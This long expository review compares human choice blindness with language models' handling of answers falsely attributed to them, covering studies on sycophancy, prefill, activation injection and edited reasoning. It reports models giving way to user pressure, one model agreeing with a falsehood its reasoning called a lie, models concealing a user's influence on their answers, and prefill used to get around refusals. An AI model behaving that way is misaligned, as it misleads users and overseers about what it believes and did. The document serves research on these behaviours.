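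Schwitzgebel treats belief as a cluster of dispositions, or tendencies to act, think and feel in certain ways. Someone who believes that the ice is thin will tend to say so, skate carefully, warn other people and feel nervous. A person can have some of these tendencies without the others, and no sharp line separates having enough of them to count as believing from having too few. Schwitzgebel compares such in-between cases to a computer that crashes only after printing. The computer is stable enough for a child playing games on a plane, but not for a friend who needs to print her dissertation. It is most accurate to describe when the computer crashes, rather than call it simply stable or unstable.

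Schwitzgebel's approach suits some participants in choice blindness experiments, although he is not writing about choice blindness. A woman might mark strong opposition to surveillance, argue in favour of it ten minutes later, and give a mildly favourable answer the following week, while still refusing to use an email service that scans her messages. A list of what she says and does in each situation would tell us more than a verdict on whether she opposes surveillance.

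Other philosophers would give a simpler answer about Juliet. Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler identify her belief with what she concludes on reflection, while David Hunter would look to her everyday behaviour. Neither approach helps much with the survey participant, because her original rating and her later argument are both statements she made on reflection. Her responses fit better with Darrell Rowbottom's suggestion that people in such cases may shift between degrees of belief as their situation changes.

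Schwitzgebel objects that this leaves us unable to say what Juliet believes while she is mowing the lawn and not thinking about race. The objection is weaker for the survey participant, because she may have held one view until the experimenter showed her the altered page and another afterwards, whereas Juliet's attitudes are split all the time.

Accepting one swap does not put someone between belief and disbelief. Schwitzgebel allows for what he calls excusing conditions. If a skater believes that the ice is thin but fails to warn others because the sun keeps him from seeing them, his failure does not count against his believing it. A well-performed card trick could be an excuse of the same kind. Ben's lapses are harder to excuse because they form a pattern. He repeats the mistake, forgets to allow extra time for the journey, and fails to realise that his new route passes the dry cleaner's.

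Describing someone as in between also doesn't explain how she got there, why she missed the swap, why another person with the same rating caught it, or how long the new answer will last. The accounts based on memory, self-interpretation and changed minds are at least attempts to explain these things. To decide whether a participant was in between, researchers would have to look well beyond a single trial, at what she says to friends, how she votes and what annoys her in the news. Strandberg and colleagues asked about the same policies again a week later, but a survey answer reflects only one of the tendencies that make up a belief.

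## Do language models defend answers falsely attributed to them?

Language models mostly don't defend answers falsely attributed to them if the user makes the false claim calmly and the model's real answer is still in the conversation. In the main test so far, nine of fifteen language models (the programs behind chatbots) objected almost every time a user said they had chosen the answer they rejected. But most models gave up their answer when the user simply said the other one was better. These results are hard to compare with the human ones because a model can look back at what it wrote, while a participant holding the wrong photograph must rely on memory.

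### How a model has access to its earlier answer

A chat model doesn't remember a conversation as a person does. Each time the user sends a message, the software normally gives the model the whole conversation again as text, including the model's own replies. This text is the model's context. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, tells them to send the full history with each request. (A newer option lets Anthropic's servers keep the history for a few minutes, which only changes who stores the record.)

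Shkolnikov (2026) describes a guessing game in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*. A user tells a model to choose a number from 1 to 10 in secret and reply only "DONE". Several questions later, the user asks for the number and the model answers 7. The state of a standard model depends only on the text so far, and that text contains no number. Suppose someone repeats the same game many times and switches off the randomness in the model's replies until the last one. The model is then in exactly the same state each time before the final question, yet its answers can differ, so it cannot have settled on a number beforehand. It may still have a strong tendency to answer 7 whenever anyone asks, without remembering any earlier choice.

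A model can therefore catch a false attribution in two ways. It can find its earlier answer in the context, or it can judge the question again and reach the same answer without checking what it said.

A model can misread a record it has been given. In *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, Zhuang, Cao and colleagues had 17 models choose between pairs of options, each with ten good or bad features, such as "very comfortable seats". The models then had to say which features belonged to which option. The full list was still in the context, but most of the models tended to attribute good features to the option they had chosen. Smaller models generally showed more of this bias, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no significant bias.

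The record can also be false. According to Anthropic's guide, developers can write the model's earlier replies themselves, and *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) reports preliminary evidence that models rarely detect a corrupted record without guidance. In the experiment below, the record was accurate and only the user's claim about it was false.

### Wu's test of fifteen models

Wu ran this test alongside the human experiment on chatbot replies, using the same kind of material. Fifteen models from eight companies, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, each compared 200 pairs of replies. For each pair, the model said which reply was better and why. With that answer still in the context, the user then sent one of three messages:

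- In the false attribution condition, the user cheerfully said that the model had preferred the reply it had in fact rejected, and asked what made that reply stronger.
- In the control condition, the user asked the same question about the reply the model had really chosen.
- In the pressure condition, the user did not misstate the model's choice, but said that the other reply was much better and that the model should reconsider.

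Nine models accepted at most 1.5% of the false attributions, and the other six accepted between 4.1% and 33.0%. Wu's human participants let 91% of swaps pass, a far higher rate than any model's, but they could not look back at their choice.

In a pilot study, DeepSeek-V3 caught 99 of 100 false attributions. In the exchange where it accepted one, it had chosen reply B because B tried to steer the conversation back to practical steps, and had called reply A repetitive and vague. When the user said the model had preferred A, it agreed, and explained that A dealt directly with the user's request, whereas B introduced a confusing tangent. The tangent was apparently the attempt to steer the conversation that the model had first favored, but the model did not mention that it had just argued the opposite.

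### When the record holds only a letter

Wu repeated the test, this time having the models name the better reply with a single letter and no reasons. If a model catches a false attribution by looking up its choice, that letter should be enough. Six of the fifteen models did still catch nearly all the false attributions. Four accepted significantly more than before, including DeepSeek-R1, whose acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. One accepted fewer, and the remaining four did not clearly change.

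The paper's abstract makes broader claims than these results support. It states that removing the reasons raises blindness from near zero to over 50%, which is true of DeepSeek-R1 but not of most of the models. It also states that detection relies on "shallow text matching rather than genuine self-monitoring". In the body of the paper, Wu attributes text matching only to some models and suggests that others reread the two replies.

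The contrast with "genuine self-monitoring" is also hard to apply to a model. If the context is the only record of what a model chose, reading it is the right way to find out. DeepSeek-R1 had even less evidence of its choice than a person who remembers deciding, because it writes out its reasoning before it answers and Wu removed this reasoning, apparently leaving only one letter as a record of the decision.

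### What counts as accepting

Wu had GPT-4o-mini sort the replies into detected, accepted and ambiguous. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, sorted them again and agreed 95.8% of the time. That is good agreement, but the 4.2% disagreement rate is higher than the rate at which nine of the models accepted a false attribution. The difference between a model at 1.5% and one at 4.1% may therefore be partly due to scoring, though the difference between 1.5% and 33% is much too large to explain that way.

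Such replies are hard to score because models are polite even when they disagree. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) collected 32,340 replies to users who had challenged an answer, from 14 models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. The models apologised, praised the user or otherwise sided with them in 85% of replies, but kept their original claim in 65%. They also kept it in 59% of the replies with an explicit apology. Two human experts agreed only 69% of the time on whether a model had kept, softened, dropped or replaced its claim.

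Wu's question, in which the user asks what makes reply A stronger, adds another difficulty because a model can list A's strengths without claiming to have chosen it. The model may treat the request as an exercise, as some people in Tübingen did with the wrong photographs.

Wu also reports that models accepted more false attributions when their first preference was weak, but counts a preference as weak when the model had chosen the reply that human raters had rejected. A model can be very sure of an unpopular choice. On these trials, the user also credited the model with the reply that the raters had preferred. If that reply was better, it would have been easier to argue for, however strong the model's first preference was.

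### Giving way to a user who disagrees

The results were very different in the pressure condition, where the median acceptance rate across thirteen models was 91.4%. Wu left out DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B because a coding error had combined the pressure with a false attribution. Wu concludes that the models were complying with the user and had not lost track of their choice. This is convincing, because most of the same models had corrected a user who calmly misstated their choice.

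Giving way to pressure is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of its own earlier or better answer. Accepting a false attribution is a different error because the model gets a fact about the conversation wrong, whereas a model that gives way may only be revising an opinion. Human raters disagree about which of two chatbot replies is better, so the choice is often debatable and some of the changes may have been reasonable. But the user offered no argument, and a model that judged the replies again on their merits would be very unlikely to side with the user nine times in ten.

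The two errors can also occur together. A model might accept a false attribution because it misread the record, or it might read the record correctly and still agree with the user. The second case would resemble covert detection in people.

Research on sycophancy suggests that models do sometimes go along with a user in this way. For Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, one language model played a user who was confidently wrong and argued with another model for up to 25 turns. The four commercial models they tested were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. On 100 questions that contained a false assumption, between 25% and 51% of conversations ended with the model endorsing the falsehood within five turns, and between 65% and 97% within 25. (These figures include the 2% to 8% of questions on which the model never gave the correct answer to begin with.)

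Tang and colleagues read the reasoning that some models write out before they reply. In 50% to 89% of the turns they analysed in which a model gave way, depending on the model and type of question, the reasoning still contained the correct position. In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro eventually agreed, although its reasoning described agreeing as a lie and included a plan to add a corrective note, which the reply left out.

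Tang and colleagues take this to suggest that the model "chooses to please a user". That goes beyond the evidence, since written reasoning may not show everything that produced a reply. But the reasoning does show that the correct answer was still available when the model gave the wrong one. Wu's experiment provides no such evidence about the six models that accepted more false attributions, and most of those models may not have written out any reasoning.

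Models can also adopt a user's answer and present it as their own. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) examines 50 replies in which a model failed to mention information that had influenced its answer. In 32, the model had adopted an answer it did not give on its own and reported no reliance on the information. In 25 of those 32, the answer came from a user's suggestion. Models left out such influences more often when their own answers were unstable (46% versus 29%).

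### Whether it matters whose answer it is

A year before Wu's test, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, studied how a model treats an answer it sees as its own. They mainly used Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small model from Google. The model chose between two answers to questions about the latitude of cities, and then had a chance to change its choice. The researchers either left the first answer in the context or replaced it with "xx". They also told the model what another language model had answered and how accurate that model was. They had invented this second model, so they could make it agree, disagree or give no answer.

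The table shows how often models changed their answer.

| Model | Whose answer, and what advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | its own, all advice | 32.5% | 13.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | its own, opposing advice | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| o1-preview | its own, all advice | 42.6% | 18.1% |
| GPT-4o | its own, opposing advice | 87.9% | 83.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | supposedly another model's, all advice | 31.3% | 33.2% |

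Gemma stuck to its first answer much more often when the researchers showed it that answer, but not when they said the answer came from another model. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model has a drive to be consistent with itself and is not simply anchored to whatever answer it sees.

However, when the instructions credited the answer to another model, they also described that model's accuracy as unknown, and Gemma may have given the answer little weight for that reason. The researchers could separate the effect of ownership from the effect of unknown accuracy by crediting the answer to another model that is exactly as accurate as Gemma.

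Opposing advice also moved the models further than it should have. Suppose a model is 80% sure of an answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks the other option. By the rules of probability, the model's confidence in its answer should fall to:

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

The model should become less sure but keep its answer. When Gemma could not see its first answer, its confidence fell on average about 2.6 times as far as it should under this rule. In the example, a fall of that size would take the model's confidence from 80% to about 37%, and it would switch answers.

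In Wu's results, too, models usually kept a visible answer of their own when the user merely misdescribed it, and usually dropped it when the user disagreed. GPT-4o behaved similarly in Kumaran and colleagues' study. It changed a visible answer only 0.7% of the time when the adviser said nothing, but 83.8% of the time when the adviser disagreed.

One of their additional experiments comes closer to a swapped trial. To check that the model was not just copying the answer in front of it, they asked it which of two numbers was even, a question it always got right. They then recorded the wrong answer as the model's own. Averaged over all kinds of advice, the model changed this answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when the record held its real answer. About a quarter of the time, it kept an answer it had never given. When it did correct the answer, it may simply have worked out the question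 again, without detecting that the recorded answer was not its own.

### Models released in 2026

Nobody seems to have repeated Wu's test on models released in 2026. The closest experiment is in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026), which tested eleven models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Huang and Zhang gave each model a short conversation that already contained a question and an answer, added one line from the user, and asked the model to answer again. They also ran each conversation without the user's line, so they could subtract the changes that would have happened anyway. In the main set of questions, the model had to say whether someone in a short story had acted wrongly.

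How often a model changed its verdict depended on what the user said. When the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often than without that statement, but a mild challenge that stated no opinion added only 5 points. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 13 and 22 points. Neither had an effect on Claude Opus 5. Across the models, the effect of a stated opinion barely predicted the effect of a challenge. Wu's pressure message both stated an opinion and asked the model to reconsider, so the 91.4% result may not hold for other wordings.

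Huang and Zhang also had a better measure of how strong a model's preference was. They asked each model about each story 21 times and counted how often its verdict varied. An opposing opinion had an effect about 40 points larger when the model's verdicts were divided than when all 21 agreed. This supports Wu's claim that weak preferences are easier to overturn, at least under pressure.

In another part of the study, the researchers replaced the answer in the record with a verdict that the model rarely gave. From the 21 answers, they could work out how often a model should return to its usual verdict if it ignored the record. When the record contained only the unusual verdict and the user applied no pressure, models returned to their usual one about half that often. When the record also contained a rationale that the same model had generated for the unusual verdict, they returned only about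 40% as often.

Reasons in the record therefore seem to make a model more likely to keep an answer, whether or not it would normally give that answer. This could explain why some of Wu's models were easier to mislead when they had given only a letter. Reasons helped much less once the user stated an opposing opinion. For verdicts the model usually gave, adding a rationale reduced the effect of that opinion by only about 3 points on average. Filler text of the same length, with claims of careful thought but no argument, provided much of the same protection.

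## Can a language model tell that words in its reply were inserted?

Language models can sometimes tell, but not reliably. They may react to an absurd word in their reply, but they almost never work out that somebody put it there. When researchers inserted plausible answers that went against Claude Opus 4.5's preferences and then asked it about them, it disowned between 9% and 35% of them. One experiment suggests that some models check an inserted word against their earlier internal states, although its author stresses that they often fail to.

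### Words in the model's own place

Prefill is text in a language model's reply that someone other than the model wrote. A developer can write the first few words of an answer and have the model continue from there, or add a whole invented reply to the conversation. Safety researchers use prefill to see how a model behaves after a bad start, and some users try to get around refusals with it.

Prefill is more like a swapped choice than a user's false remark is, because the conversation contains no real answer to contradict the false one. The participant in the card trick also holds only the wrong photograph, though she can compare it with her memory of the face she pointed at. A model has no such memory, but it has something that might serve the same purpose.

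For each word in a text, a language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises them in a series of layers. The last layers turn them into a prediction of the next word. Suppose someone inserts the reply "bread" after a question about a painting. The activations just before "bread" depend only on the text up to that point, so they reflect what the model would have said. When the user later asks about "bread", the model can use those activations as well as the words.

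### Lindsey's experiment

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey tested whether models use their earlier activations in this way. He works at Anthropic, so he could change the activations inside its Claude models, which outsiders cannot do.

In Lindsey's experiment, the user gives the model a sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall", and asks which word it thinks about when it reads the sentence. Before the model can answer, Lindsey inserts an unrelated word, such as "bread", as its reply. The user then asks, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Models typically answer that it was an accident.

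Next, Lindsey makes an activation pattern for "bread" by recording the model's activations when it is about to talk about bread and subtracting its average activations for 100 other words. He adds this pattern to the activations for the sentence about the painting, which comes before the inserted reply, and has the user ask the same question again. The text of the conversation is the same, but Claude Opus 4.1 now claims that it meant to say "bread" and makes up a reason why the word came to mind. In this case, the reason is so strange that the model then takes back its claim.

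Lindsey repeated the test with 50 random pairings of sentences and words, and had another model judge whether each reply accepted the inserted word. He also ran three checks:

- He added the pattern for a different, randomly chosen word, in case any disturbance would make the model accept "bread".
- He added the right pattern to the user's later question instead of the sentence. This did not make the model accept the word more often, so the pattern had to come before the reply.
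- He asked the model to repeat the sentence, to make sure the pattern had not simply overwritten it.

The experiment covered nine Claude models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Opus 4.1, and versions that Anthropic had trained not to refuse requests. The matching pattern reduced denials most in Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, and had some effect in many of the others. In Opus 4.1 it worked best at a layer slightly over halfway through the model. It had no such effect at the layer about two thirds of the way through, which had given the best results in Lindsey's other experiments.

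### What the model checks

A model that judged "bread" only by the words in the conversation would have given the same answer both times, because the words were the same. The actual model's answer changed when Lindsey changed the activations before the inserted word, so the answer must have depended on those activations. Changing them was like altering a participant's memory in the card trick to match the swapped card. Lindsey concludes that some models compare the words that appear in their reply with the words they had been about to produce.

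Another possibility is that the pattern changed what the model associated with the sentence, not what it was about to reply. If the model now connects the crooked painting with bread, "bread" is a sensible answer, and the model could conclude this by reconsidering the original question, without consulting any earlier intention. Asking the model to repeat the sentence does not rule this out, since it could copy the words correctly and still connect them with the wrong thing. Lindsey accepts that a model could draw on anything between the raw text and a finished plan for its reply. The experiment shows that the models used more than the words, but it does not identify exactly what they used.

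Later work gives some support to the idea of a plan. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that chat models given an open-ended request have largely settled on a topic before producing the first word. If researchers insert an opening on a different topic, the models become less certain about what comes next.

Lindsey cautions that models usually failed to introspect in his experiments, and that he tried only a few wordings of each question. Adding patterns to a model's activations also creates a condition that didn't occur in its training, and a pattern meant to represent bread may carry other meanings too. The results could have a simple explanation, such as a narrow mechanism that checks how likely a word was. The best layer for adding a pattern differed between experiments, which suggests to Lindsey that models have several such mechanisms rather than one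 general ability to introspect.

Lindsey compares the models using each one's largest reduction in denials across all the layers and pattern strengths he tried. The best of many noisy results is usually partly due to luck, so these figures probably exaggerate the effect.

### The bias towards answering yes

A detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate, which is how often a model reports interference when there was none. A model that always answers "yes, someone changed that" would catch every insertion.

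Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, found an extreme case of this problem in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. They used Lindsey's method to add a word's pattern to the activations for one sentence, then asked the model whether it detected an injected thought there. By their first measure, it detected strong patterns in the earliest layer 97.3% of the time. They then added the same patterns and asked questions whose answer is obviously no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment.

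The strongest patterns in that layer multiplied the odds of "yes" over "no" by about 24 for the question about injected thoughts, and by about 25 for the obvious questions. The two shifts were almost identical in all 40 combinations of layer and strength. The patterns made the model more likely to say yes to anything, which explained all of its apparent success at detection.

Hahami and colleagues then set tasks in which saying yes would not help. The model correctly identified which of ten sentences had the pattern up to 88% of the time (chance was 10%), and which of two sentences had the stronger pattern up to 83% of the time (chance was 50%). Both results held only for patterns in the early layers. Even this small model could therefore use some information about disturbances to its activations, though its yes-or-no answers gave no evidence of this.

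Lindsey's main result is better protected against the objection that a pattern simply pushes the model towards "yes, I meant to say that". If it did, the pattern for a random word should do so too. Lindsey compared trials using the matching pattern with trials using either no pattern or a random one, whichever had produced fewer denials, and the matching pattern still led to fewer.

The models' initial denials lack a similar control. Lindsey inserted the word in all three conditions he compared, so the results don't show how often a model would disown a word it had really produced. The question suggests there may have been an accident, and a polite model might apologise for its own word too.

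Several groups have tested related abilities in open models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) lists two replications of Lindsey's finding that models can detect patterns added to their activations. It also describes a study in which a small amount of extra training raised detection to up to 95.5%, with no false alarms. That addresses the yes-bias, but it doesn't show how well models do without the extra training. These studies also tested detection of patterns in the activations, which aren't visible in the conversation, rather than inserted words. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the "bread" experiment on Claude models newer than Opus 4.1.

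### When the inserted word is absurd

In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) asked 19 open models 100 simple factual questions and altered their replies as they wrote them. Whenever a model wrote "the", software immediately replaced it with an unrelated word, such as "scarf" or "canoe", and the model had to continue from there. Each model answered every question once with each of 100 different words, and once more with the phrase "Mandela effect", a popular name for a shared false memory. Nobody asked the models whether they had noticed anything, so any remark about the odd word was unprompted, like concurrent detection in people.

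Three of the 19 models also served as judges and classified all the replies by majority vote. Depending on the model, 1% to 46% of replies included a remark that a word was out of place. Between 62% and 97% became incoherent or repetitive, or kept returning to the odd word, although some of these gave the correct answer. Asked for the capital of Australia, one model wrote, "Canoeberra is canoeberra. Wait, I mean Canberra."

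Models almost never said that a word had been substituted. The highest rate for any model was 1.3%, and the overall rate was below 0.1%. When models commented on the odd word, they usually invented an innocent explanation. One said the user's question seemed to contain a typo. Another apologised for writing "Rowboat" and claimed it had meant to write "That's all!" A third claimed it had been trying to be playful. People in the survey experiments made similar mistakes when they assumed they had misread a question.

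The figure for substitution is rough. If a model tried to report that "the" had been replaced, the "the" in its report would be replaced too, and one attempt came out as "Lantern is replaced with lantern". On the other hand, some replies counted as reports of a substitution were not really about interference. One model, whose list of the days of the week began with "Hammock", was correcting the list when it wrote that hammock should be replaced with Sunday.

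False alarms are a smaller problem here, because the models weren't asked a question they could wrongly answer yes to, and a normal answer contains no odd word for them to remark on. But the test also gave them no reason to suspect interference, and a strange word is much more often a typo or a joke.

### Surprise is not recognition

Cetoli also measured the surprisal of each model's own text. A word's surprisal is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that word, so unlikely words have high surprisal. In all 19 models, the words after a substitution had higher surprisal than the words of a normal answer, by an average of 0.06 to 0.54 depending on the model. A rise of 0.06 means the model typically gave these words about 6% lower probability, and a rise of 0.54 means about 42% lower.

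Cetoli takes this as a sign that every model registers the intervention internally, which is true only in a weak sense. A model's predictions become less certain after "canoe" appears in a sentence about Australia, whoever wrote it. To show that a model recognises interference with its own reply, researchers would have to put the same odd text in a user's message and find that the model reacts differently.

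The size of the rise was also only weakly related to how often a model commented on the odd word. The rise was largest in gpt-oss-20B, which commented in 13% of its replies. Mistral-Small-24B had the second-largest rise and commented in only 3%, while Qwen2.5-14B had a rise of 0.18 and commented in 46%.

Asvin G. and Lindsey came closer to separating a model's reaction to its own text from its reaction to strange text. They had five chat models answer the same 20 prompts, then measured how certain each model was of the next word as it processed its own answers and the others'. All the answers were ordinary, but every model was most certain when processing its own. The difference was essentially absent in the smallest models they tested and greatest in the largest. It was also absent in a version of Llama that had not yet been trained as a chat assistant.

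A model's predictions can therefore reflect whether a text is its own. However, Asvin G. and Lindsey found that models use a different mechanism to report a prefill in words, and that it operates only just before they give their verdict. If this is generally true, a model checks for an insertion when someone asks, rather than noticing it at the time and not reporting it. This is closer to retrospective detection. It would also help explain why Cetoli's models were so often thrown off without reporting interference.

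Cetoli's test is also much cruder than swapping a participant's choice. A participant who picked a face and received a photograph of a canoe would notice, but that would not show whether she would notice the wrong face. A fair comparison needs coherent inserted text that the model might have written, but that expresses a view it does not usually take.

### Edited reasoning

Researchers can also alter the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave four open models their own reasoning on exam questions, after altering half of the texts. They warned the models that someone might have changed the reasoning and asked whether anyone had.

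They report accuracy, which already takes false alarms into account. If a model detects a share *h* of the altered texts and raises false alarms about a share *f* of the unaltered ones, then with equal numbers of each:

accuracy = (*h* + 1 − *f*) / 2

A model that always answers yes has *h* = 1 and *f* = 1, and scores 50%, the same as guessing. The four models mostly did only slightly better than that, often by a margin that could have been due to chance. This was true even when half of the reasoning was missing or all of it came from another model. They did best when the altered text contained an irrelevant sentence about the Amazon rainforest. In a related test, where a model had to spot the change while continuing its reasoning, accuracy fell below chance when the inserted sentence was on topic but did not follow from the previous step.

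The models also detected changes to another model's reasoning about as well as changes to their own. Napa and colleagues conclude that the models were noticing something odd, not relying on special knowledge of how they themselves reason. In early trials without a warning, the models did not comment on the changes at all.

In an earlier, informal study of two open models, which Napa and colleagues set out to extend, the false-alarm rate varied widely with the task. In one test, DeepSeek-R1 had instructions to behave harmfully, and the researchers inserted a thought about giving ethical advice. The model called the thought foreign in 38% of cases, and wrongly reported an insertion in 2% of cases where there was none. In another test, they asked it ordinary multiple-choice questions and left its reasoning alone, and it wrongly reported tampering 0.1% of the time. That figure rose to 20% when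 they told it to get the answers wrong on purpose, apparently because the conflicting aims confused it.

### Plausible opposite answers

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) ran the closest match to a choice blindness experiment in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. They asked models to choose between everyday alternatives, such as indie and blockbuster games, and worded each question in several ways. They kept only the questions on which a model always made the same choice, so they knew the model had a stable preference, which the 2005 face study could not establish for its participants.

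The researchers then inserted text in favour of the other option. The inserted text was the start of the model's answer, a complete earlier reply, or part of its written reasoning. After the model continued the conversation, they asked whether any of its earlier text was not its own, and it had to answer "me" or "not me". They also recorded whether its final choice returned to its usual preference.

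Claude Opus 4.5 answered "not me" to between 9% and 35% of the opposing insertions, depending on where the text stood. It never gave that answer in conversations with no insertions. Of the results on inserted text, this one is the least likely to be explained by false alarms, because a model with a general tendency to disown text would also have disowned some in those conversations. With the prompts that worked best, the same model disowned 95% of insertions in its reasoning. How much of that increase was better detection depends on how often those prompts would also lead it to disown its own text.

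Rejecting the text and rejecting the preference did not always go together. The table shows how often Opus 4.5 did one without the other.

| Where the opposing text stood | Disowned the text but kept to the inserted preference | Claimed the text but did not keep to the inserted preference |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| A complete earlier reply | 4% | 28% |
| Written reasoning | 11% | 25% |

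In one example, the conversation contained an invented reply in which Opus 4.5 chose blockbuster games. When the user asked for one final answer, the model chose indie games and did not mention the earlier reply. It could have considered the question again and reached its usual answer without noticing the swap. In a person, the same behavior would suggest that they had noticed the swap and kept quiet.

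Further tests by Wang and colleagues suggest that models disown text mainly because of its style and go back to their own choice mainly because of the preference it expresses. When Opus 4.5 answers "not me", it may be like a survey participant who notices that the handwriting on the sheet is not hers. She can catch the swap this way without remembering any of her answers.

The researchers also tried longer, more realistic conversations, but the results were less clear. When they inserted earlier replies in which the model had supposedly taken harmful actions, Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of them. They had no examples of the model really behaving that way, so they could not measure how often it would wrongly disown such replies when it had written them. It may have disowned the inserted replies because they described bad behaviour.

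On programming tasks, which did include the models' own work for comparison, GPT-5.2 and the Gemini models were more likely to claim a successful attempt than a failed one, whether or not they had written it. Some judgments also depended on hidden formatting marks that the testing software had left in the text. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly all of the programming work that came from other models, but it also disowned most of its own successful work, so its answers are almost no evidence of whether it could tell the two apart.

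## What does a false explanation show about whether a model has beliefs?

A language model that explains an answer it never gave is mistaken about the conversation, but this is only weak evidence that it has no belief about the subject. People make the same mistake and still have beliefs. This does not show that models have beliefs too, because we credit people with beliefs based on everything else they say and do, and researchers have only recently begun to collect similar evidence for models.

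### The argument against model belief

Suppose a model says that a patient probably doesn't have kidney disease. The user replies that the model has just said she does, and asks why. The model points to her age and blood pressure. A sceptic might adapt the argument that people who defend a reversed answer never held the original opinion:

1. The model explained an answer it never gave.
2. Anyone with a belief about the patient's kidneys would have noticed that the answer was not theirs.
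3. Therefore, the model has no belief about the patient's kidneys.

The first statement is true of some replies, although most of the models that Wu tested almost always corrected the user. The second is as doubtful for models as it was for people, who can overlook errors even about things they know. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) mentions the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" People readily answer it without noticing that the story is about Noah. They still believe that Noah built the ark, but the question didn't prompt them to check it against that belief.

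The second statement also confuses a belief about the patient with one about the conversation. The model is wrong about what it said, but it might give its original answer again if another user asked about the same patient.

The main theories of belief do not require a believer to notice when someone attributes to it an opinion it never gave. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) distinguishes several theories. On some, having a belief means having certain tendencies to act and reason, or behaving in a way that makes sense if we assume the belief. On others, it means having an internal state that represents the world in a certain way. A model that accepts a false attribution could still meet any of these conditions. A stricter theory also requires conscious feelings. If models have none, then on that theory they have no beliefs, whether or not they notice false attributions.

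Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements for beliefs in language models. An internal state counts as belief-like to the extent that it is accurate on questions the model should be able to answer, stays coherent when someone rewords the question, works the same way across subjects, and guides what the model writes. The list doesn't include noticing a false attribution. A sceptic could add it because, as Grzankowski and colleagues point out, nobody has settled how many features of human belief the definition should include. But under that stricter definition, many of the people who defended reversed answers in surveys would also lack beliefs.

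A weaker version of the argument survives these objections. It follows a pattern that Grzankowski and colleagues call the robustness strategy. If a model fails at a task that some ability should let it do, we should be less confident that it has the ability. How much less depends on how often a believer would make the same mistake. Suppose we start out thinking that the model is as likely to have the belief as not, and that a model without it would accept the false attribution 90% of the time. If a model with the belief would accept it half the time, the probability that our model has the belief falls from 50% to:

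(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 36%

If a believer would accept it only 5% of the time, the probability falls to about 5%. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

### The parity reply

People who defend the idea that models have beliefs often reply that the same doubts apply to humans. Jessica (2026) recounts such an exchange in *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, a post on a statistics blog. An audience member objects to the word "beliefs" because it isn't clear that language models have them as people do. The speaker answers that it isn't clear what people's beliefs are either, or whether they are consistent.

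The parity reply works well against the sceptic's second premise, that a believer always notices a reversed answer. If that is true, none of the people who argued for a reversed answer in the Swedish moral survey had an opinion on the subject, and most of us would sooner reject the premise than accept that. But someone who thinks people make up their opinions when asked might accept it, and the parity reply gives them no reason to change their mind.

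The reply is much less useful as an argument that models do have beliefs. An answering machine can't detect that someone has replaced its recorded greeting, but this similarity to people doesn't give it beliefs. We credit the survey participants with opinions on other evidence. They give mostly steady answers when nobody interferes, they vote, sign petitions and argue with their relatives, and they catch many of the changes to their most extreme answers.

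Grzankowski and colleagues argue that if a model behaves as though it has beliefs, we may assume it does until we find a reason not to, though they are more cautious about consciousness. A common objection is that models learn to predict human writing, so they would sound as though they had beliefs even if they had none. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that a system can learn to reason because reasoning helps it predict text. Herrmann and Levinstein similarly point out that evolution selected people for reproduction, yet people can often tell what is true. Both answers show that a model trained to predict text could have beliefs, but we still need evidence that a particular model does.

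### What comparable evidence would look like

Three tests would provide for models roughly what we already have for people.

- **The same answer in fresh conversations.** With no earlier reply to read, the model cannot simply repeat itself. Researchers should also change the order of the options, because a model that always picks the first one would look consistent.
- **The same answer under rewording.** Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a cup to the right of a dog, which is the same situation as a dog to the left of a cup. A model that accepts one description and rejects the other has no clear view of where the cup is.
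- **Later decisions that fit the answer.** A model that thinks the patient is probably healthy should be less willing to recommend a test, even when nobody reminds it of its diagnosis.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, come closest to running these tests. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, working out who is the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They asked each model 16 separate questions about each case. Three asked for a probability, such as the chance that the patient had the disease, and the other 13 asked for a decision.

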